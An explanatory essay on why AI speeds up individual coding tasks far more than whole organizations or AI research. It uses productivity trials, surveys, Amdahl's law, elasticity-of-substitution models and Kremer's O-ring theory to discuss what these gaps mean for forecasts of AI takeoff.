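# Why AI speeds up tasks more than organizations, and what that means for takeoff forecasts

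## From faster tasks to faster AI research: the question

Software developers and AI researchers now hand much of their work to AI systems. This can save a lot of time on a single task, such as writing a piece of code, but the organization often gains much less. At the AI company Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, AI tools raised the number of recorded code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

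A task-level gain is how much faster people do one kind of work with AI, or how much more of it they get done. A system-level gain is how much more finished output the whole organization or research program produces. The difference between the two matters in practice to any company that buys AI tools. It matters more at companies that build AI, because their finished output is better AI, which can then do more of the work of building the next version. How fast that process could run depends a good deal on how much of a task-level gain becomes a system-level gain.

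### One software change, from idea to use

Suppose users of an app report that its export button does nothing. Somebody on the team opens an issue, an entry in the project's task list where colleagues describe the fault and agree on what to do about it. The developer who takes the issue writes the repair on a branch, a separate version of the code that can be changed without affecting anyone else's work. Once the edits form a sensible unit, the developer records them with a short description as a commit, which the team can reverse later if it causes trouble.

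When the repair looks complete, the developer submits a pull request so that colleagues can review the change. They read the code, may ask for alterations, and eventually merge it into the main branch, the version that everyone shares. The button still won't work for users until the team packages the code as a release, with a version number and a list of changes, and users install it. If the app is new, people must first find it and decide they want it.

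Demirer and colleagues treat this sequence as a hierarchy in which lines of code combine into files, files into commits, commits into pull requests, and so on up to releases. Each step up needs new effort in review, coordination or design, which writing more code does not supply.

AI started at the bottom of the hierarchy and has been moving up. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, began as an autocomplete tool that suggested code as the developer typed, and the developer did everything else. Coding agents, which followed in early 2025, are AI systems that take a task described in ordinary language and carry out the steps themselves, looking through the existing code, editing several files, running tests and trying again when a test fails. Some agents work while the developer watches and approves the edits, and others work alone for long stretches. In May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent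 that developers can assign an issue to, as they would to a colleague. It works on a remote machine and notifies the developer when a pull request is ready. Tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way, so the two kinds of agent overlap.

An agent of the second kind could do all the work on the export button between the issue and the pull request. In the workflows that Demirer and colleagues studied, people would still be mostly responsible for deciding that the button needed fixing, checking the fix and releasing it.

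Those remaining stages can become bottlenecks, which are inputs or stages that limit total output when everything around them speeds up. If a team's agents produce fifty pull requests a day and its reviewers can read only ten carefully, the other forty wait or get a careless reading. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as more code moved around the company. The same thing happened outside engineering, where employees working with AI came up with far more ideas and initiatives than the company could pursue.

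Careless review leads to rework, which is later human effort spent correcting output that passed review but was wrong. The repaired export button may pass every test and still damage very large files, and weeks later an engineer has to stop other work to find out why. Such bugs are fairly common even at good companies. Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, and found that an automated review by its own model, Claude, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible before they reached users. This suggests that human review also misses bugs and that AI can catch some of them. Research on the quality of AI-written code is divided. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites evidence of technical debt, meaning shortcuts in code that make later changes harder, but also a controlled experiment in which developers found code that others had written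 with AI no harder to build on than code written without it.

### AI research as a production process

An AI laboratory writes a great deal of software, and everything above applies to that work, but code is only one input to a better model. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would help a model learn mathematics. The researcher first has to judge whether the idea deserves a trial ahead of many others. Someone then has to assemble the data, write and debug the training code, and watch for signs of failure while the experiment runs, possibly across many machines. Finally, the researcher has to interpret the result and decide whether to drop the idea, test it at a larger scale or build it into the next model.

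*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. The research group Epoch AI attempted a finer breakdown in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is modeled on O\*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks. It lists more than sixty tasks in six categories. Quite a few are very different from anything a coding test covers, such as keeping large clusters of chips working or restoring a training run that has gone wrong.

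To assess what AI can speed up, it helps to divide the inputs to AI research into code, experiments, computing power, judgment and coordination. AI has plainly changed coding. This matters a lot because researchers in an earlier round of interviews by Epoch AI described engineering work such as coding and debugging as central to their jobs and especially time-consuming. They disagreed widely about how soon AI would automate their field, mostly because they disagreed about when it would take over the engineering.

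Experiments are different because they use computing power. A researcher who writes experimental code in a tenth of the time can prepare ten times as many experiments, but the laboratory's chips can run only so many at once. More careful design may get more information out of each run, but researchers still need to run experiments.

Judgment means deciding which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that a large gap remained in choosing goals. Coordination is even harder to measure. Epoch AI contrasts adjusting one small model, which makes a convenient test, with running five projects at once across a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success. A speedup in the first kind of work is fairly weak evidence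 of a speedup in the second.

### Takeoff and the feedback loop

AI research differs from most other work because its product can become one of its inputs. A laboratory trains a model that is better at research. That model takes on more of the experiments and code for its successor, so the successor arrives sooner. The successor is more capable and takes on still more of the work. Chan and colleagues add that a laboratory could run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, working around the clock and much faster than people, for as long as it had the computing power.

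The loop starts to operate, weakly, as soon as AI gives researchers any real help, even without full automation. In its most extreme form, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree widely about how long it would last and whether anything so abrupt will happen at all. The research organization Forethought places itself between the skeptics and those who expect extremely rapid change. Its estimates concern a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms drive accelerating AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. If such an explosion occurs, Forethought sees about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years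 of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

### From a gain on tasks to a rate of progress

Takeoff forecasters have plenty of evidence about tasks but much less about the overall pace of research. Epoch AI criticizes forecasts for relying on what is easy to measure, such as training compute or the length of tasks AI can complete, when neither directly shows how close AI is to doing AI research. Anyone who uses these measurements to forecast takeoff must therefore decide how to convert them into a pace of research.

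AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, sets out a series of milestones in AI research ability. For each gap between two milestones, it estimates how long human researchers alone would need to cross it and how much AI at that level of ability would speed up the work. A simulation turns the two estimates into calendar time. The result depends heavily on the second estimate. Timing coding tasks can't provide that estimate, because task speedups must first be converted into a research speedup.

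Getting there from a task-level gain takes several steps, and people often use the word "productivity" for all of them.

| Quantity | Meaning | Why the gain may shrink before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Coding speed | How much faster staff produce code with AI | Coding is only part of a researcher's job, and some of the extra code is of little use |
| Researcher uplift | How many times faster staff without AI would have to work to match what they achieve with it | Faster researchers still share a limited supply of computing power |
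| R&D speedup | How much faster research advances once computing power and other inputs count as well as labor | Some AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster research does not by itself provide |
| AI progress speedup | How much faster AI capabilities improve overall | Further improvements may be harder to find |
| Feedback | Whether the improved AI makes the next round of progress faster still | |

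Researcher uplift means the same employees doing everything faster, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes this from hiring, since a company with four times as many similar employees would gain much less than one whose existing employees worked four times as fast. Uplift also differs from the share of work that AI performs, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes as a measure for the public to track. That share is useful to know, but AI could do 90% of the work in a laboratory without making its researchers anything like ten times as fast.

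On the step from code to researcher uplift, Kwa (2026), writing for the AI evaluation organization METR, points out that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. If uplift were fourfold, Redwood Research would expect research to advance a little over twice as fast, because experiments would still compete for the same chips. It would expect AI progress as a whole to be about 1.75 times as fast. These numbers are rough guesses, and other plausible assumptions about the importance of computing power would change them considerably.

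AI progress can keep accelerating even if most of the speedup on individual tasks is lost before it reaches AI research as a whole. Suppose AI makes coding ten times faster but AI progress only 1.3 times faster. A year's worth of progress at the old rate then takes about nine months. If the resulting models raise the overall speedup to 1.6, the next year's worth takes seven and a half months, so progress is accelerating despite the losses. If the speedup stays at 1.3, progress is faster than it used to be but no longer accelerating.

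It would also be a mistake to assume that a rising speedup means accelerating progress. Suppose the speedup does rise to 1.6, but the easy improvements have run out and the next equal step in capability takes twice as much research. That step now takes fifteen months, so progress has slowed even though AI is helping more than before. Progress accelerates only if the overall speedup grows quickly enough from one generation of AI to the next to more than offset the rising difficulty of the work. We can't tell whether it will from a single measurement of the gap between coding and finished research. Forethought reasons similarly about two obstacles, a fixed supply of computing power and the months it takes to train each new model. It expects both to slow progress, but thinks that more efficient experiments and training runs might let progress keep accelerating anyway.

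There is now one outside estimate from near the end of the chain, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimates range widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, a doubling is a substantial acceleration, though far smaller than the eightfold rise in code. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a bottleneck can be hard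 to see until the work around it speeds up enough to reach it.

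## What a measured productivity gain measures

Researchers have timed people working with and without AI, asked people how much AI helps them, and had AI models read records of people's work and estimate how long it would have taken without AI. The results range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a thirteenfold time saving. Some of the spread is because AI tools improved a lot between the earliest and latest measurements. Much of the rest is because the researchers measured different quantities.

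### One week's work, five answers

Suppose an analyst who works forty hours a week gets their first AI tool and spends one hour of the week using it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken twenty hours by hand. The team values the dashboard no more than one hour of the analyst's ordinary work. The analyst's other thirty-nine hours are unchanged.

| Measure | Result for this week |
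|---|---|
| Speed on the task chosen for AI | 20 times as fast |
| Speed on everything the analyst did this week | About 1.5 times as fast (59 hours' worth of work in 40) |
| Speed on the analyst's old mix of tasks | No change |
| Value of the week's work | No change |
| AI's share of the work | About a third (20 of the 59 hours' worth) |

Every row describes the same week correctly. The analyst will probably remember the twentyfold speedup, though the team has gained nothing.

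A whole company's gain from AI can be expressed as a speedup of its staff or as an increase in their number. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calls the first measure, researcher uplift, serial labor acceleration. The second, parallel labor acceleration, is the factor by which the company would have to expand its staff to get the same gain without AI, if the new people had the same skills and knowledge as the existing ones. The parallel figure is larger because extra people have to divide up the work and keep one another informed. If a company could match its AI tools either by doubling everyone's speed or by quadrupling its staff, its serial acceleration is two and its parallel acceleration is four. Anyone who mistakes the four for a speedup will overestimate the speedup by a factor of two.

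Greenblatt also defines current work acceleration, which is how much slower the company would have been at doing last week's work without AI. This applies the second row of the table to everyone in the company, and it has the same weakness, because last week's work may include plenty of dashboards. AI's share of the work is even harder to interpret. People often spend a long time learning enough about a problem to give an AI system good instructions, and it isn't obvious whose work that is. These distinctions matter when a company publishes a single figure. An Anthropic staff poll, for example, gave a fourfold productivity gain, which Greenblatt thinks is far above the company's serial labor acceleration.

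### Why time savings exceed value

Economists face a similar problem when they measure how much people save from a price cut. People buy more of a good when it becomes cheaper, so the saving looks larger if it is calculated from their new basket of purchases than from their old one. METR (2026) applies the same reasoning to working time and concludes that the gain in value should lie between the speedup on a worker's old tasks and the speedup on the new ones.

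METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The original day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a speedup of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a speedup of 50%.

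The gain in value is at least 33%, because with AI the engineer could have repeated the old day's work in six hours and spent the other two on more of the same, finishing a third more of everything. An engineer who chooses a different mix must think it worth at least as much. The gain is at most 50%, because before AI the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours but chose other work, so the old day's work must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new day's. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the general result in *Formal Uplift*, assuming that workers make the best use of their time and that doubling every part of the output doubles its value.

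The two limits can be far apart. In another of METR's examples, a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while each document still takes one hour. If the value of the engineer's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, the speedup is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, and the value of the work rises by 124%.

The new-task figure is most misleading for work that nobody did before AI because it took too long. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that adds little value and that a person does only because AI has made it quick. The analyst's dashboard is an example. The analyst never thought it was worth twenty hours but did think it was worth one, so its value presumably lies between the two. Counting all twenty hours as a gain values the dashboard at the top of that range. Cunningham and Whitfill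 show that this overstatement has no upper limit.

One of the two began building personal apps with Claude Code once a new model could produce a working app from a single request. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain, but someone who had built almost no personal software before can't have needed it very much. Kwa gives similar examples from METR, including a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of one project's statistical methods for a single check.

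Substitution can also go unnoticed within a category of work. In 2025 Tamkin and McCrory estimated that Claude raised productivity across the economy by about 17%, based on people regularly using it for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and finishing each in 80% less time. METR objects that the 80% comes from tasks people actually asked Claude to do. A worker who gets a paragraph translated in a fifth of the time is not necessarily five times as fast at all the translating the job used to involve.

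AI can also make valuable new projects possible, and a measure based only on old tasks would miss them. METR adds that people don't always allocate their time well. They may overrate how much AI helps, or use it on something unimportant now to learn a skill for later. If this happens enough, the speedup on new tasks could even fall below the speedup on old ones.

### Timing developers with and without AI

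A randomized trial can come close to measuring speed on the old mix of tasks if people choose the tasks before they know whether they will have AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran such a trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed real tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, though they could use other tools or none. They completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each.

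Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6 both with and without AI.

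The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The setting was also hard for AI. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found evidence that both facts contributed to the slowdown, as did the AI's unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The paper cautions that people working on small new projects, or in code they don't know, might have gained substantially. The tools are also long out of date. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured is probably the more lasting finding, because so much later evidence depends on what people say about their own productivity.

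Earlier experiments in real workplaces found gains of 14% to 51%, but they measured output by counting lines of code, commits or pull requests. Those results may be consistent with METR's. Developers in the METR trial wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, so a researcher who counted only lines would probably have reported a productivity gain, even after allowing for the extra time the work took.

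### When developers refuse to work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, including coding agents. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. The ten developers who had returned from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

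The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to join a study that would take it away for half of their tasks, and these were probably the people who expected to gain most from it. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Both kinds of refusal remove large speedups from the data, so the estimates are likely to be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more likely to refuse and lowered the estimates further.

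Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR doesn't say how this affected the estimate. If developers dropped the tasks that were slowest without AI, working without AI would look faster than it was, and the estimate would again understate the benefit of AI.

Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took, because they often worked on an unrelated task while an agent was busy. Counting the same hour toward both tasks would make AI look slower than it was, and forgetting time spent supervising an agent would make it look faster.

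Other problems concern value more than time. Some developers said they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that suited AI, so the time they saved may exceed the value they gained. Some also said that code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed with and without AI, so the true gain could be larger or smaller than the measured one. METR judged these problems less severe than the refusals. Overall, it thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much more.

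*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimates how the missing data might change the measured speedup. It estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save them at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the high end of those observed, which gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD deliberately leaned toward high values and doesn't offer this as a best guess. The true speedup could still be higher, because the method can only extrapolate from speedups that appear in the data. Developers held back the sort of task that falls far outside that range, such as one that takes two hours with AI and twenty without.

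### Asking workers and reading their transcripts

Researchers can still survey people who won't give up AI for an experiment. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and doctoral students. It asked separately about speed and value, and defined value as what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR worded the value question three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

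The difference fits the argument about substitution, and METR had expected it to be larger. Someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken thirty times as long without it could honestly report an overall speedup of 3.9, even if the website hardly mattered.

One of the value questions asked how long the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, also without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. These are close to the serial and parallel measures for a single person, so METR expected larger answers to the question about copies, but it didn't clearly find them. Respondents may have been reporting a general impression of how useful AI is instead of working through each question.

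There are other reasons to think the answers are too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR's own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group. AI may help less with their work, or METR's earlier trial may have influenced them too much, but METR leans weakly toward thinking that they know how easily people overestimate and correct for it. Respondents also retrospectively estimated their gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times. At about that time, the developers in METR's first trial believed AI sped them up by a similar amount, but they were slower with it.

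Transcripts of sessions with coding agents provide a record of work that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It used an AI model to estimate, from a summary of each session, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR then divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The resulting time-savings factor ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

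METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. They cover only work that people chose to give to Claude Code, and anyone with other duties gains less overall. In METR's illustration, a researcher spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. The researcher does twenty hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times overall. The estimates of unassisted time also tended to be too long. METR compared 34 of them with estimates by its staff and found that the AI model's were usually higher, partly because they were based on a general engineer rather than the specialist who did the work. The measure of time spent may also inflate the gain, since it leaves out any ten-minute period in which someone read the agent's output without typing.

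Cadillac tasks were also common. In one small check, a staff member went through eight pull requests and judged that the equivalent of three and a half of them was work they would not have done without AI. That work made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand, so nearly half of the apparent saving came from work that nobody would otherwise have spent the hours on. Eight pull requests are far too few for a general estimate, but Anthropic's staff similarly reported in an internal survey that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude.

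The person with the highest time savings also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 on active days, while nobody else averaged much more than 1.5. METR takes this as a sign that its trials may have missed part of the benefit of AI because they compared tasks one by one. But some of the extra tasks people run in parallel may not be worth much, so a high time saving may again exaggerate the gain.

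### Measurements from later in 2026

Epoch AI has since applied a version of the transcript method to OpenAI, using the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer working alone without AI. Epoch AI then added up the estimates to get a daily total for each of 41 core contributors. This total exceeded 24 hours on 2% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2025, about 1% in the second half of 2025, and 8% in the second quarter of 2026.

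A day like that would be impossible without AI, so these engineers almost certainly produce some code much faster. It is weaker evidence about their typical day, since about three-quarters of the working days contained less than twelve hours' worth of work. The three models' estimates also often differed by a factor of 2.5 on how long a pull request would take, though they matched closely on which pull requests were bigger. Epoch AI regards the results as an upper bound for the same reason that METR does, since engineers without AI would have built less, or built something different.

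In November METR tried to get around the refusals by giving every participant AI. The pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each person either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of the same script, which trains an existing AI model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

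Because the task is fixed, participants can't switch to other work, such as dashboards, and because nobody has to give up AI, the keenest users have less reason to decline to take part. But the result compares two models, so it leaves out the benefit of having AI at all. If Opus 4.6 made people faster at this task, the total gain from Fable 5 would be larger than 1.8 times. The task also suits AI well, with a clear goal and a score that anyone can check, so the same ratio may not hold for the rest of a researcher's job. METR's assessment of Anthropic, from the same month, doesn't supply the missing measurements, because METR was estimating how fast the company's models improve, which depends on computing power and many other things as well as the speed of its staff.

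The most direct recent test of whether speeding up work leads to more finished work comes from outside AI research. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that began in March with quantitative researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen researchers two months of Claude Code and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers than the control group. Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more than those who hadn't, but early adopters may well have been more productive to begin with.

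The trial measured the effect of offering people a tool, which is smaller than the effect of using it. By Anthropic's figures, 42% of the researchers with access used AI for analysis, but so did 35% of the control group, so the two groups worked in fairly similar ways. Six months is also a short time to finish a social science paper, so some of the additional projects may still become papers, unless the researchers have started more than they have time to complete.

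## Amdahl's law and how easily one kind of work replaces another

Even if AI had made the social scientists in Anthropic's trial many times faster at data analysis, they might have finished few extra papers, because a paper also needs a good question, a sound interpretation and a lot of rewriting. Speeding up one kind of work adds more to the finished output when that work is a larger share of the job, and when extra work of that kind can more easily replace the other kinds.

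### The arithmetic of time shares

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding and the other 20 on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 2 + 20 = 22 hours, so it gets done about 1.8 times as fast. If coding became a hundred times as fast, the work would take 20.2 hours, a speedup of 1.98.

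More generally, let s be the share of working time that went on coding before AI, and g the speedup on each hour of it. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1−s) + s/g, so the overall speedup is

1/((1−s) + s/g)

This is Amdahl's law. As g grows, s/g shrinks toward zero and the overall speedup approaches 1/(1−s). With s = 0.5, the overall speedup can't exceed 2, however fast the coding gets. Once g is large, speeding up another part of the job helps more. At s = 0.5, going from tenfold to infinitely fast coding raises the overall speedup from 1.8 to 2, but extending the tenfold speedup from 50% to 60% of the job raises it to almost 2.2.

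The law is named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. Amdahl (1967) disputed the then-common view that computers could advance only by having many processors work on a problem at once. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were what Amdahl called data management housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. A specialized machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, which limited computers to five to seven times the sequential speed. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much. The paper contains no equations, and the formula came later.

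Amdahl's law compares the time needed for the same work before and after. To get 1.8 times the output, the researcher would spend the 18 spare hours in the old proportions, producing 1.8 times as much of everything, including code. The law therefore rests on an unstated assumption that the researcher needs the same mix of work afterwards, which is often false. When code is quick to write, the researcher might test ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run, and so get more than 1.8 times the results.

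### Changing the mix

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one kind of work replaces another. If coding becomes g times as fast, the best ratio of code to other work rises by a factor of g^σ. At σ = 0 the ratio doesn't change, and at σ = 1 a tenfold speedup raises it tenfold. The two kinds of work are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

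A standard formula with this property is the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Let c and o be the amounts of code and other work, each as a multiple of its level before AI. Output, also as a multiple of its old level, is then

Y = [s·c^ρ + (1−s)·o^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

At σ = 1 the formula turns into c^s · o^(1−s), which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

If the researcher now spends a share x of the week coding, c is g·x/s and o is (1−x)/(1−s). The value of x that makes output largest satisfies x/(1−x) = g^(σ−1) · s/(1−s). Putting it back into the CES formula gives researcher uplift in the form that Kwa uses:

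U = [s·g^(σ−1) + (1−s)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 both exponents are −1, so the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, but as σ approaches 1, g^(σ−1) is close to 1 + (σ−1)·ln g, so U approaches g^s. The table applies the formula to the researcher with s = 0.5 and g = 10.

| σ | Hours of coding in a 40-hour week | Code produced | Other work produced | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
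| 0 | 3.6 | 1.8 times as much | 1.8 times as much | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 9.6 | 4.8 times as much | 1.5 times as much | 2.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 times as much | The same | 3.2 |
| 2 | 36.4 | 18 times as much | About a fifth as much | 5.5 |

The same tenfold speedup in coding is worth three times as much in the bottom row of the table as in the top row. When code is a poor replacement for other work, the researcher codes less than before and spends the freed hours on whatever is now scarce. The researcher gives up most other work and codes nearly all week when code is a good replacement for it.

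U has a ceiling only if σ is below 1. Then g^(σ−1) shrinks to zero as g grows, and U approaches (1−s)^(1/(σ−1)). With s = 0.5, the ceiling is 2 at σ = 0, 4 at σ = 0.5 and 16 at σ = 0.75. At σ = 0.9 it is about 1,000, which is too high to matter for most purposes. At σ = 1 or above, U keeps growing as long as g does.

Even when no ceiling is near, the benefit of further speed can be small. A further 1% of coding speed raises U by 1% times the share of the week still spent coding. At σ = 0.5, that share is 24% after the first tenfold speedup, so the next 1% raises U by only 0.24%.

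Laboratories can move money as well as time. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out how a research team should divide a fixed budget between people and machines, including AI, when the tasks are complements. The formula for the rate of progress has the same form as the one for U, with spending in place of hours. A small improvement in the machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of the budget. If machines take a fifth of the spending, making them 10% more productive speeds up research by about 2%. Their share falls as they get better at the tasks they already do, but it rises when they take on more of the tasks, so Jones finds larger gains in that case.

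### When effort can't move

All of this assumes that the hours saved on coding can go to other work. Suppose instead that a team has five programmers and five people who do everything else, and nobody can do the other group's job. When AI makes the programmers ten times as fast, c becomes 10 and o stays at 1, so output is

[s·g^ρ + (1−s)]^(1/ρ)

Demirer and colleagues analyze this case for software, where one stage feeds the next. They call it a significant simplification because developers would in practice shift their effort, but the full problem has no neat solution. As g grows without limit, the gain approaches (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)) if σ is below 1, and has no upper limit otherwise.

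| σ | Gain at g = 10, effort fixed | Gain at g = 10, effort moved | Ceiling, effort fixed | Ceiling, effort moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 2.0 | 1.26 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | None | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | None | None |

The row for σ = 0 shows that the speedup can be lower than the 1.8 given by Amdahl's law, even though people often cite the law as the pessimistic case. The law's figure depends on programmers being able to help with the rest of the work. If effort can't move and the mix can't change, faster coding produces only unused code.

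At σ = 0.25, Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software development, the ceiling is about 1.26 if effort stays fixed and about 2.5 if it moves. The second ceiling is always 1/(1−s) times the first. Once writing code takes almost no effort, everyone can move from coding to the other work, which grows by a factor of 1/(1−s). Output grows by the same factor because code is no longer scarce.

Assuming that effort is fixed is reasonable for the first months after a company adopts a new tool. Reviewers have limited hours, and a programmer can't learn to judge research directions in a few weeks. Over a few years, the company can retrain people, hire differently and reorganize, so the formula that lets effort move between kinds of work becomes more realistic. People who already do both kinds of work, as many researchers do, may start shifting their effort immediately. An AI company may never finish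 adjusting if new models change which work is scarce every few months.

The difference can mislead anyone estimating σ from an observed gain. Suppose coding becomes ten times as fast and output rises 1.8 times, with s = 0.5. If people have already moved to the slow work, σ must be 0, and output can at most double. If nobody has moved yet, σ is 0.5, and output could eventually quadruple. Choosing between these forecasts requires checking how people are spending their time.

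A productivity gain also shrinks as work passes through several stages with fixed effort at each. If σ = 0.25, every stage depends equally on the previous stage's output and its own staff, and the first stage becomes infinitely productive, the next three stages produce 26%, 10% and 5% more. Most of the gain is lost at the first handover. Demirer and colleagues show that this pattern is typical of complements. They also show that a tool used near the end of the process adds more to final output than an equally powerful one at the start.

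### O-rings and weak links

Economists studied this sort of dependence long before coding agents existed, mainly to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) begins with the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. In the paper's model, making a product requires n tasks, and a worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's full value that remains after that worker does a task. Expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together.

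With ten tasks and a q of 0.95 for each, the average product keeps 60% of its full value. Raising one q to 1 adds about 3 percentage points. If AI made the other nine tasks perfect, the same improvement in the tenth would add 5 points, so the remaining human task would matter more. Extra workers can't make up for lower quality within a single chain, because Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. A firm can run more chains, but it needs more people for every task in them.

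Unlike Amdahl's law, which concerns time, Kremer's theory concerns mistakes. If an AI system does one task very quickly but keeps only 80% of the product's value, where a person kept 95%, each finished product is worth about 16% less. The theory also differs mathematically from Amdahl's law, because it multiplies the q's, the shares of value kept at each task. This resembles Cobb–Douglas, which has no ceiling of its own, but output per chain is still limited because no task can be done better than perfectly.

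In another version of the model, people do the tasks in order and can discard faulty work before spending more on it. The most skilled workers then take the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most value. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands. By the same reasoning, a company would benefit from giving a fast but unreliable AI system the early stages and keeping its best people for the final checks.

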